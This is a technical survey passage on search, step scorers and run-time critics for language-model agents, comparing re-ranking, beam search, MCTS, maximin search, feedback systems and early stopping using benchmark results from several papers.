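1. Propose several actions.
2. Have a language model predict the result of each one.
3. Propose and predict again from each predicted state, down to a fixed depth.
4. Estimate the value of the states at the bottom and pass the totals back up.
5. Execute the best first action, then plan afresh from the real response.

| Procedure | Real actions while choosing one step | Must restore or copy states | What can mislead it |
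|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | None | No | Scores of untried actions |
| Beam search | One per branch kept | Yes | Scores of unfinished runs |
| MCTS | Many | Yes | Scores, and too few visits |
| Simulated lookahead | None | No | Scores, and wrong predictions |

### Restoring a state, and actions that rule it out

Beam search can start with N fresh copies of an environment, but when two surviving candidates come from the same branch, the search has to copy that branch's environment in its current state. MCTS repeatedly returns to earlier states. Copying or restoring a state takes no extra work in mathematics, where the state is just the text so far, and little in a resettable environment like the WebShop shopping site.

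Search is harder for software agents, most of which run in isolated systems called Docker containers. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gives these containers as its main example of "non-serializable" environments, whose state can't be saved at an arbitrary step and loaded again. A checkpointing tool for containers exists, but it doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes.

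Replaying the same actions in a new container is an alternative, but it repeats every slow compilation and test run. The result can also differ, because it may depend on the clock, the order in which processes run, or outside systems. If each action had a 99% chance of having the same effect again, a 40-step replay would reach the right state only about 67% of the time.

Websites fall in between, because an agent can usually go back to a page but can't take back an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree search around this difference. It calls an action safe if it changes only temporary things, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and destructive if it changes stored data. The system guesses whether an action is destructive in two stages. Before the agent acts, it treats most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive, with exceptions for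 labels such as "search" and "back". Afterwards, it checks the network traffic. A GET request normally just reads data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally change it. The guess can be wrong in either direction, for instance when a site submits harmless searches by POST.

The search explores safe actions early and puts off destructive ones. After it executes a destructive action, it marks every earlier state as invalid and continues from the current page as the new root.

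Going back to an earlier page also needs care, because the page may have changed. The system opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can restore from a URL, and repeats the remaining actions from there. Before each action, it compares the page with a stored snapshot. If they don't match, it abandons that branch and leaves the main tab unchanged. With GPT-4o as the agent, Dihan and colleagues report a success rate of 54.6% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. That figure is for the whole system, which also filters out invalid actions and merges duplicates.

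### Re-ranking in software repair

When states can't be restored, an agent can still use re-ranking or choose among complete runs that each start in a new container. Zainullina and colleagues tested both methods with a critic, a model that estimates action values, trained on 80,000 recorded runs. They call re-ranking "1-step lookahead", although it doesn't simulate the results of actions. The table shows the percentage of issues solved in a random sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified. If a run crashed or exceeded the model's context limit, the agent could start over up to ten times.

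| Method | Agent based on Qwen2.5-72B | Agent based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| One run, re-ranking four candidates per step | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of five runs | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Best of five re-ranked runs | 40.0 | 40.0 |

With the Qwen agent, a single re-ranked run did as well as the best of five ordinary runs and needed only one container. Combining the methods helped further, since re-ranking gives the selector better runs to choose from. On all 500 issues, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight candidates per step and 15 runs. GPT-4o gained less from re-ranking, perhaps because the critic wasn't trained on any of its runs. But on 50 issues, the gap between 29.2% and 34.0% is only two or three issues.

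Generating extra candidates takes fairly little compute because they all share the same history, and processing that history takes most of the compute in a long run. But the critic has to process it too, and the gains levelled off at eight candidates. Re-ranking also raised the critic's average scores on runs that went on to fail, which suggests that the agent was now taking actions that the critic scored too highly. Zainullina and colleagues recommend retraining the critic on such runs.

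The critic's discount factor γ can also discourage useful steps, because it multiplies the value of a success by γ for every step taken to reach it. With γ = 0.95, running the tests once more lowers the value by 5%, so a re-ranker will tend to skip that step. In their experiments, the agent succeeded more often as γ approached 1. Its runs also got longer, because it stopped leaving out steps such as reproducing the bug.

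### SWE-TRACE and the cost of running in parallel

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, compared pruning during a run with the usual practice of making several complete attempts in parallel. One model reads the issue and the repository and writes a rubric, which lists, for example, the files that should matter and the kind of change to expect. A scorer then rates the run so far, plus each candidate action, against the rubric. The rating u(a) shifts the agent's own probabilities:

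new probability of a ∝ π(a) × exp(β u(a))

If two candidates are equally likely and score 0.8 and 0.5, then with β = 5 the agent picks the higher-scoring one about 82% of the time. With β = 0, the scores have no effect. The system also keeps only the best few candidates before trying any in the environment.

These are the results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and method | Issues solved | Minutes per issue | Environment executions |
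|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one run | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, parallel runs | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, pruning | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, one run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, parallel runs | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, pruning | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Pruning needed about a third as many executions as parallel runs and took a little over half as long. Its 1.3-point lead in issues solved is much less certain, since that is a difference of six or seven issues. The 4B model gained less than two points from either method, so a scorer doesn't help much when the agent rarely proposes a good action.

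It is surprising that this works, because Han and colleagues trained the scorer to compare complete runs and then applied it to partial ones. The rubric may make this transfer possible, because a scorer can check partway through a run whether the agent is looking at the right file.

They also used search to produce training data. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they knew which tests and code mattered. A checker with this hidden information chose the best of several candidate actions at every step, which produced short, direct runs. Training on these runs instead of ordinary successful ones raised the 4B model's score from 33.6% to 37.8% and the 30B model's from 56.4% to 59.2%, and cut the text they generated by 21.5% and 29.3%, respectively. In reinforcement learning, adding the rubric score to test results as a reward brought another 2.7 and 2.4 points over test results alone.

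### AgentPRM: a scorer trained on value and progress

AgentPRM, the scorer by Xi and colleagues, is the most detailed test of beam search with a step scorer on agent tasks. Its training objective has two parts:

loss = value loss + β × progress loss

value loss = average of ½ [M(sₜ, aₜ) − Q̂ₜ]²

progress loss = average of [(M(sₜ, aₜ) − M(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

M is the model's prediction and Q̂ is the label. Xi and colleagues set β to 1. The value loss penalizes errors in each prediction, and the progress loss penalizes errors in how the prediction changes from one step to the next.

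In the sneaker run, the correct values after steps 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.3. One scorer predicts 0.75 and 0.45, and another predicts 0.45 both times. Every prediction is off by 0.15, so their value losses are equal. But the first scorer predicts the drop of 0.3 exactly and has a progress loss of zero, while the second predicts no drop and has a progress loss of 0.09. Without the progress term, the two scorers would have the same training loss.

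The labels come from generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, applied to 16 complete runs per task. Xi and colleagues compared them with labels made from rollouts, using one run per task and 16 continuations from each of its steps. The rollout method took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent moves objects and opens doors. Its scorers also did worse in 8×8 beam search, reaching 70.5 on WebShop and 88.3 on BabyAI, compared with 76.0 and 89.8 using the advantage estimation labels.

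Part of that gap may come from how they turned rollouts into labels. A step got a 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, and a 0 otherwise. Each continuation from the canvas page succeeds three times in ten, so at least one of 16 succeeds more than 99% of the time. The page would therefore get the same label as a much better one, hiding the effect of the bad click. Averaging the 16 results, as in the previous section, would have kept the difference, but the experiment doesn't test that.

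Here are the 8×8 results with a 3-billion-parameter agent. The figures are success rates, except BabyAI's, which are average rewards. TextCraft is a game of crafting items from ingredients.

| Guide | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, agent trained on its own successful runs | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Scorer of outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Scorer of value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
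| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With test sets of 100, 90 and 97 tasks, the 21.5-point lead on WebShop is far too large to be chance, but the 0.7-point lead on BabyAI is too small to be meaningful. The progress term can't explain the whole lead, because the value-only scorer also learned from different labels, with the final reward copied to every step. The term does explain some of the lead, since results dropped in both beam search and best-of-N when Xi and colleagues removed only that term from AgentPRM.

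Widening the search did not always help. On WebShop, the agent's score with the value-only scorer rose from 50.5 with a 2×2 search to 59.0 with 4×4, then fell to 54.5 with 8×8. With AgentPRM, it kept rising, from 61.0 to 72.5 to 76.0. When a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter agent used the outcome scorer, its score fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search widened. The same model scored 30.5 without search, after training on expert runs.

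AgentPRM can also pick the best of N complete runs, and this turns out to be a strong competitor to its own beam search:

| Method, with AgentPRM as scorer | WebShop | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 runs | 64.5 | 91.4 |
| Best of 64 runs | 74.0 | 94.4 |
| Beam search, 8×8 | 76.0 | 89.8 |

On WebShop, beam search beat best-of-64 by two points, or two tasks out of 100. It also uses less compute, because it carries eight branches forward instead of 64, and it beat best-of-8 by 11.5 points. On BabyAI, beam search scored lower than both best-of-8 and best-of-64. A developer with a scorer like this should therefore try best-of-N first and adopt beam search only if it scores higher with the same compute.

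Xi and colleagues also tried AgentPRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it led to steadier improvement than the other scorers. However, they used only its score for the final step as the reward.

### A negative result in mathematics

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (October 2025) reported in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that tree search brought no benefit over best-of-N. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model, with a PRM from the same family, on 23 sets of problems. States in mathematics are easy to copy, which should have favored search.

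| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |
| Best of eight, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-eight, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated much more text. Greedy best-first search always expands the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished solution, so a single inflated score can determine the answer. A more elaborate method that decided at each step when to stop sampling candidates did no better than beam search.

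The model found a correct solution to 79.8% of the problems within eight attempts, so the scorer's ability to recognize correct solutions limited performance. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on the two kinds of problem that the PRM had trained on. Beam search has to rely on the weaker early scores. The researchers' version of MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked best among the tree searches.

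They also compared ways of turning the step scores of a complete solution into a single number for best-of-eight:

| Score used for the whole solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7% |
| Lowest step | 72.2% |
| Average | 72.1% |
| Product | 72.0% |
| Highest step | 68.8% |
| Sum | 67.6% |

The top four methods are too close to rank. Of the other two, using only the highest score hides every mistake as long as one step looks good, and adding up the scores favors longer sequences of steps. Ten mediocre steps at 0.5 add up to 5, while five good ones at 0.9 add up to only 4.5.

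Search may have helped on WebShop and not here because the scorer was never far from the end of a WebShop run, where scores are most reliable. Xi and colleagues limited those runs to six rounds. BabyAI allows 20, and best-of-N beat search there. This fits the explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it. Another possible reason is that a web agent gets new evidence after every click, while a language model solving a math problem has only the problem and its own earlier text.

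In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the literature that tree search works best when a reliable test, such as a unit test or a numerical check, can verify the finished result. The step scores can then be rough, because the final decision doesn't depend on them.

### Why more candidates can make a search worse

A reasonable scorer can mislead a search. For example, suppose one candidate is viable and worth 0.7, while the others are each worth 0.3. The scorer adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each value.

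The scorer does well when there is only one rival. The difference between the two scores averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the rival scores higher about 8% of the time. With seven rivals, the best of them scores higher about 29% of the time, and with 31 rivals, about 52%. The scorer is as accurate as before, but each added rival is another chance for a scoring error to put a rival ahead, and the search picks whichever option scores highest.

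A search repeats this choice at every step. If the agent faces seven such rivals at each of five steps in a row, keeps only the top candidate each time and cannot recover from a wrong choice, it has an 18% chance of staying on a viable path through all five. Best-of-N makes the choice only once, at the end, when the scores are most reliable.

In the same example, keeping two of the eight candidates instead of one lowers the chance of losing the viable one from about 29% to about 13%. Halving the error to 0.1 helps far more, lowering that chance to about 1.4%.

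Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general version of this. With v viable candidates, w others and a score error of standard deviation σ, the probability that the top-scoring candidate is not viable is at least

Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ʷ]

for any λ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any other before the random error. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate scores below some cutoff, and the second is the chance that at least one of the others scores above it. In the example, the best choice of λ gives a bound of 12%. The true figure is 29%, so the bound is safe but loose.

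Sampling fewer candidates only partly solves the problem, because the pool must still contain a viable one. If each sample is viable with probability 0.1, eight samples include at least one viable candidate 57% of the time, and 32 samples do 97% of the time. More samples therefore help up to a point and then start to hurt, and a weak agent makes both problems worse. The value-only scorer's rise and fall on WebShop is consistent with this trade-off.

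### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan offer a remedy that leaves the agent and the scorer as they are and changes only which branches survive. Ordinary beam search keeps the m candidates with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the m candidates with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B √(sum of similarities over all pairs)

The second sum runs over every ordered pair of kept candidates, including each candidate paired with itself. The method calculates similarity from the PRM's internal representations. Similarity is 1 for identical candidates and near 0 for unrelated ones. The larger B is, the less the search relies on the scores.

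A scorer tends to make the same mistake about similar candidates. If it overrates one canvas shoe, it will probably overrate them all, and a beam full of canvas shoes then has no good candidate left. Joo and Klabjan show that when errors vary smoothly with the representation, the penalty equals the largest possible total error for the kept set. Maximin search therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed total.

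Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. Two are nearly identical canvas shoes (similarity 0.9) with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. The third is a rubber-coated shoe with a score of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.3, the two canvas shoes get 1.58 − 0.3 × √3.8 = 1.00, while the better canvas shoe and the rubber-coated one get 1.50 − 0.3 × √2.2 = 1.06, so the search keeps the second pair. With B = 0.1, it would keep both canvas shoes.

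Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

| Model and budget | Best-of-N | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
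| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search had the best or equal best result in 14 of 16 comparisons across four benchmarks, and with a budget of 16 it added only 0.27% to the running time. This consistency is more convincing than the size of any single gain. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search, but the individual scores they list give averages of 3–28%. Most of the improvement comes from two competition sets with 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as a gain of 88%. On MATH-500, maximin search beat best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

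In a further test on 100 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced accuracy by 12.7% in relative terms with ordinary beam search and by 1.4% with maximin search. However, accuracy also depended on B. Four fixed values gave accuracies between 71% and 78%, and a rule that recalculates B from the variation in scores within each solution gave 79%.

There is no evidence yet on how well maximin search works for agents. Like beam search, it needs several branches and so has to copy states. If only one candidate survives each step, the penalty is the same for every candidate, and maximin search becomes ordinary re-ranking. An agent running in a single container that can't be copied would therefore not benefit from it.

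### Lookahead in a simulated environment

An agent that can't restore states can still plan several steps ahead if a model predicts what would happen. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, use one language model to propose actions, predict their results and estimate the value of the states it predicts. The planner scores each action as

Q(o, a) = r′ − step penalty + γ V̂(o′)

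where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, o′ is the predicted next observation, and V̂ is the estimated value of what follows. In a typical configuration it considers four actions at each point and looks three steps ahead. Without reuse of earlier answers, that takes up to 169 model calls (21 to propose actions, 84 to predict results and 64 to estimate values) for a single real action.

The predictions need information that the model may not have. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid where some squares are hidden holes, and a simulator without the holes' positions will predict that stepping into one is safe. So after each attempt, the agent writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole it fell into. It keeps a fact only if adding it to the simulator's prompt improves the simulator's predictions of the finished attempt.

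Holt and colleagues gave each agent 300 steps per environment, enough for many attempts, and added up the rewards. CrafterMini is a small world where the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | FrozenLake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld A | ALFWorld B | ALFWorld C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 ± 20.4 | 150.3 ± 44.9 | 21.3 ± 9.5 | 22.9 ± 12.1 | 19.5 ± 8.4 |
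| Facts, no lookahead | 20.2 ± 12.2 | 149.7 ± 55.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 15.5 ± 6.5 | 10.6 ± 3.7 |
| Lookahead, no facts (Tree of Thoughts) | −56.2 ± 4.8 | 51.4 ± 118.6 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 5.2 ± 1.8 |
| Neither (ReAct) | −265.2 ± 33.6 | 92.0 ± 57.2 | 12.6 ± 0.4 | 12.8 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 0.4 |

The combined planner has the highest average on every task, but the intervals are wide. Its lead over the agent with facts and no lookahead is clear only on ALFWorld A and is almost zero on CrafterMini. Lookahead without facts did worse than no planning on the three ALFWorld tasks, and a separate ablation also showed that unguided lookahead can hurt performance.

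Errors build up with depth here too. If the simulator gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets three in a row right about 73% of the time, so the value estimate after the last step often describes a state that the agent will never reach. A developer can measure this beforehand, without running the agent, by having the model predict the next observation at each step of recorded runs and comparing its predictions with what happened. The results show how many steps ahead it is worth looking.

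## Correcting, stopping or extending a run in progress

Many agents attempt a task only once, so there are no other runs or branches to choose from. A system can still use a running score to change how that attempt goes. When the shopping agent opens the canvas shoe and the value falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a system that monitors the score can respond in several ways. It could also have asked the agent for more candidates before the click.

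| Response | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Give written feedback | A flat stretch, or a drop with a known cause | The agent may give up a good plan |
| Go back to an earlier state | A sharp drop | Useful work is lost, including detours that the task needed |
| Abandon the run | A low value | A success is lost, with everything spent on it |
| Sample more candidates | A weak best candidate, when others could be much better | Only the extra samples |

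In the sneaker example, continuing from the canvas page is worth 0.3, and starting a new run is worth 0.5 but takes a full run. Going back to the search results is worth 0.6, because the agent may click the canvas shoe again. If the agent also learns that canvas lets in water, it will choose one of the other links, which are worth 0.9 on average. A score alone is therefore enough to raise the value from 0.3 to 0.6, but raising it to 0.9 requires an explanation of what is wrong with the shoe. Real systems often also use a stronger model to write the advice, and that model may end up doing part of the task itself.

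A flat score is harder to interpret than a falling one, because the agent may be either repeating a failed command or reading files it needs.

Checking more often also causes more false alarms. Suppose each value estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system reacts to any apparent drop of 0.3 or more. A step that changes nothing triggers a false alarm 1.7% of the time, but over 20 such steps the chance of at least one is roughly 29%.

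### When an interruption does more good than harm

Suppose a run will fail with probability p if nobody interferes. An interruption turns a failure into a success with probability r (recovery), and a success into a failure with probability d (disruption). The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used this rule to explain why an accurate critic can make agents worse. Their critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

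The table gives success rates on HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, and on ALFWorld's household tasks. "Best variant" is the best of four combinations of undoing or warning, each with or without calibrated scores.

| Agent | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, best variant | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
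| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

Interruptions helped only where the agents nearly always failed. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the Qwen agent failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. These rates put the threshold at 82% and the predicted gain at about 4.5 points. An agent with the same r and d that failed half the time would lose 22 points. With the same r and d, even the drop to 0.3 in the sneaker run would not justify an interruption, because the chance of failure there is only 70%.

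Vasudev and colleagues also tested how much the critic's timing mattered. On HotPotQA, the Qwen agent scored 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic triggered them, and 49% when they were equally frequent but random. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves, not from their timing. In every case where the critic turned a success into a failure, the interruption came in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

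More detailed feedback had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, the Qwen agent's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but the MiniMax agent's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Even a perfect predictor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised the Qwen agent's score from 57.0% to 64.7%, while perfect selection between two complete runs would have reached 68.0%. Developers who can run the agent twice may therefore want to compare that option with interruption before building anything more complicated.

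### SWE-PRM and written feedback for software agents

SWE-PRM, a 2025 system, has a language model check a software agent's run against a list of common errors, such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to finish. It then gives the agent written feedback. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, reran it on three newer agents with Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic. The results are for 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs:

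| Agent | Resolved without SWE-PRM | Resolved with SWE-PRM | Added cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | $0.15 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | $0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | $0.12 |

The weakest agent gained and the strongest lost, but with only 100 issues these differences are suggestive at best. The pattern fits the rule above, since a weaker agent has more failing runs to correct and fewer successful ones to disrupt. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the critic had more knowledge than the weakest agent but no more than the strongest. The rerun has no condition that distinguishes between these explanations.

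Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, come closer to separating them, because they kept the agent fixed and changed the critic. Their critics build on SWE-PRM's approach, with 12 categories of error. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reports which errors it sees, says how serious they are, and gives a sentence or two of guidance. These are the results for an agent based on Qwen3-32B on all 500 issues:

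| Critic | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, general guidance only | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to suggest exact actions | 40.6% |

Most of the gain in the last row came from Opus, the stronger model, solving the issues itself. In a sample of 50 issues, with feedback every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from Opus in 23 cases. When Opus could give only general guidance, the agent copied that much in one case. The guidance still tripled the success rate, so advice from a stronger model can help without any copying. It also raised the cost per issue from $0.05 to $0.28.

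The trained 8-billion-parameter critic was much smaller than the agent, so its 5-point gain is better evidence that the advice itself helps. It also raised the success rate of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen agent from 20.0% to 25.2%, and cut the cost per issue from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps. However, Gandhi and colleagues trained the critics on other issues from the repositories used in the benchmark, so the critics may have learned something about that code. On 300 issues in other programming languages, each of the two agents gained 2 points.

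Part of the benefit may also come from a reminder to submit the work, which the critic adds after step 100 of 150. A step counter could send the same reminder without a model. With an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, the agent based on GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work in 70% of runs, up from 36% without a critic, and its success rate rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. Training the critic raised the success rate to 35.8%.

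### Wink: feedback in production

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) tested written feedback on coding agents that developers at Meta use daily. A language model reads the run at fixed intervals and decides whether the agent is ignoring its instructions, stuck in a loop or repeatedly misusing a tool. If so, the model writes a correction, which the system inserts into the agent's context without showing it to the user. The model runs in parallel with the agent, so it doesn't slow it down. It gives a yes-or-no verdict and the type of problem, not a numerical value.

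Another language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of the 5,194 runs with a single correction and 79% of the 5,360 runs with several. These rates overstate the effect of the corrections because they include agents that would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered by the time a late correction arrived.

They ran two comparisons that had a control group. In the first, the detector checked runs every five steps but corrected only some of them. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without corrections and 15.1% with them. The second was a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half:

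| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Failed tool calls, as a share of all calls | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3%, not statistically significant |

The trial did not measure whether the agents completed more tasks. Engineers intervened less often, which suggests that the agents needed less help, but there may be other reasons. Either better timing or better content of the corrections could explain these results, and the trial had no group with randomly timed or generic reminders to distinguish the two.

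### AdaPRA: checking the work as well as the record

*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor that inspects the agent's files. The agent works on Kaggle data science competitions, where it trains models and submits predictions. In one competition, it had to sort voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The run's log contained no error message, but the supervisor opened the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip and traced them to the wrong path.

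The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the work every 10 turns on the easier tasks, every 20 on the harder ones, and whenever the agent tries to finish. For each criterion in a rubric, it estimates how important the criterion is at that stage and the probability that the agent has met it. The agent sees only criteria with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6, each with a suggested fix. An earlier version reported every criterion, most of which had passed, and the agent acted much the same whether or not the report contained a failure.

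The agent, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, made five attempts at each task and kept its files between attempts. The table shows its average position on the Kaggle leaderboard, as a percentile, using the best of the five attempts:

| Supervisor | 38 easier tasks | 54 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| AdaPRA, reading only | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| AdaPRA, able to run code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

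Being able to run code added 6.0 points on the easier tasks and 4.3 on the harder ones. The supervising model is the same in both rows, so its general ability can't explain the gains. The gain is statistically significant only for the easier tasks, and the gains shrink to 3.2 and 1.2 points when scores are averaged over attempts instead of taken from the best one.

DataPRM, the small scorer that chose well among finished data analyses, made this agent worse even though it also runs code. It judges steps one at a time, so it can miss problems that span many steps, such as stopping at the first model that works. It is also much smaller than Claude and was built for a different kind of task, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

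The whole gain over an unsupervised agent may depend on having a stronger supervisor, since Naik and colleagues did not test the Qwen model as its own supervisor. Claude's reviews accounted for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder tasks. More frequent reviews catch errors sooner but interrupt the agent more, and they didn't always improve results. With one attempt per easier task, the average percentile was 48.4 without reviews, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10, and 52.7 with one every 5.

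### SmartSearch: rewriting a weak step

A system can also correct the weak step and continue from there. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching. In the paper's example, the agent looks up Kevin McCarthy's birth date, finds the politician born in 1965, and concludes that he is not the actor it is looking for. Adding "actor" to the query brings up the right man, born in 1914.

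The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent completes a run.
2. A scorer gives each query 1 or 0. A query scores 1 if it brings up enough new documents, the task needs the information, and the results contain it.
3. For each query that scores 0, a language model writes a better one, guided by the scorer's explanation.
4. The agent continues from the new query, which produces a new ending to the run.

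The scorer sees the correct answer, so the procedure works during training but not when a user asks a new question. Wen and colleagues used it to generate training runs for a 3-billion-parameter agent. In the final stage of training, they tested rewriting and query scores separately. The figures are average percentages of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions:

| Training method | Correct answers |
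|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 34.8 |
| With rewritten queries | 35.1 |
| With query scores added to the reward | 35.8 |
| With both | 37.5 |

Rewriting alone added only 0.3 points, but it added 1.7 when the reward also included the query scores. The model that scores and rewrites the queries is the same size as the agent, but it learned from the outputs of a stronger, 32-billion-parameter model. Live use would need a scorer that doesn't know the answer and a way to restore the earlier state. Searching rarely changes anything, so restoring the state is easier here than in most agent tasks.

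### Abandoning a run

Stopping a failing run saves money but solves no extra tasks. The usual measure is therefore the cost per solved task. Suppose an agent normally spends C in total and solves S tasks. Early stopping avoids costs of A, adds M for monitoring, and kills K runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task falls only if

A − M > K × C/S

Early stopping therefore has to save the full average cost of a solved task for each success it loses by mistake. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether it saves enough to do this for software agents. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to predict failure from the agent's three most recent actions and responses, labelling every part of a failed run as failing. The monitor averages the predictions of five such models at step 5 and every three steps after that. To allow for repeated checks, they set the threshold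 using the highest score that each successful run reached at any check.

These are the results for 425 SWE-bench Verified issues, with two different agents:

| Agent | Monitor | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs kept | Total monitoring cost | Change in cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 5.0% | 99.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 90.8% | $4.18 | +8.4% |
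| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.0% | 100.0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 32.3% | 95.7% | $127.13 | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was by far the best at telling failing runs from successful ones (AUC 0.747, against 0.561 for StopLoss), but its checks cost more than they saved. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss cut the cost per solved issue by 24.2% for the GPT agent. But it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded (40 of 144), although the threshold was meant to limit this to 5%. Developers should therefore set the threshold using runs from the same kind of task, and report the number of tasks solved alongside the cost.

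*BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent predicts that it cannot finish within its budget. This saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the agent's internal activations, from the first round onwards. It sets the thresholds for all rounds together, so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, passes every check. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't give.

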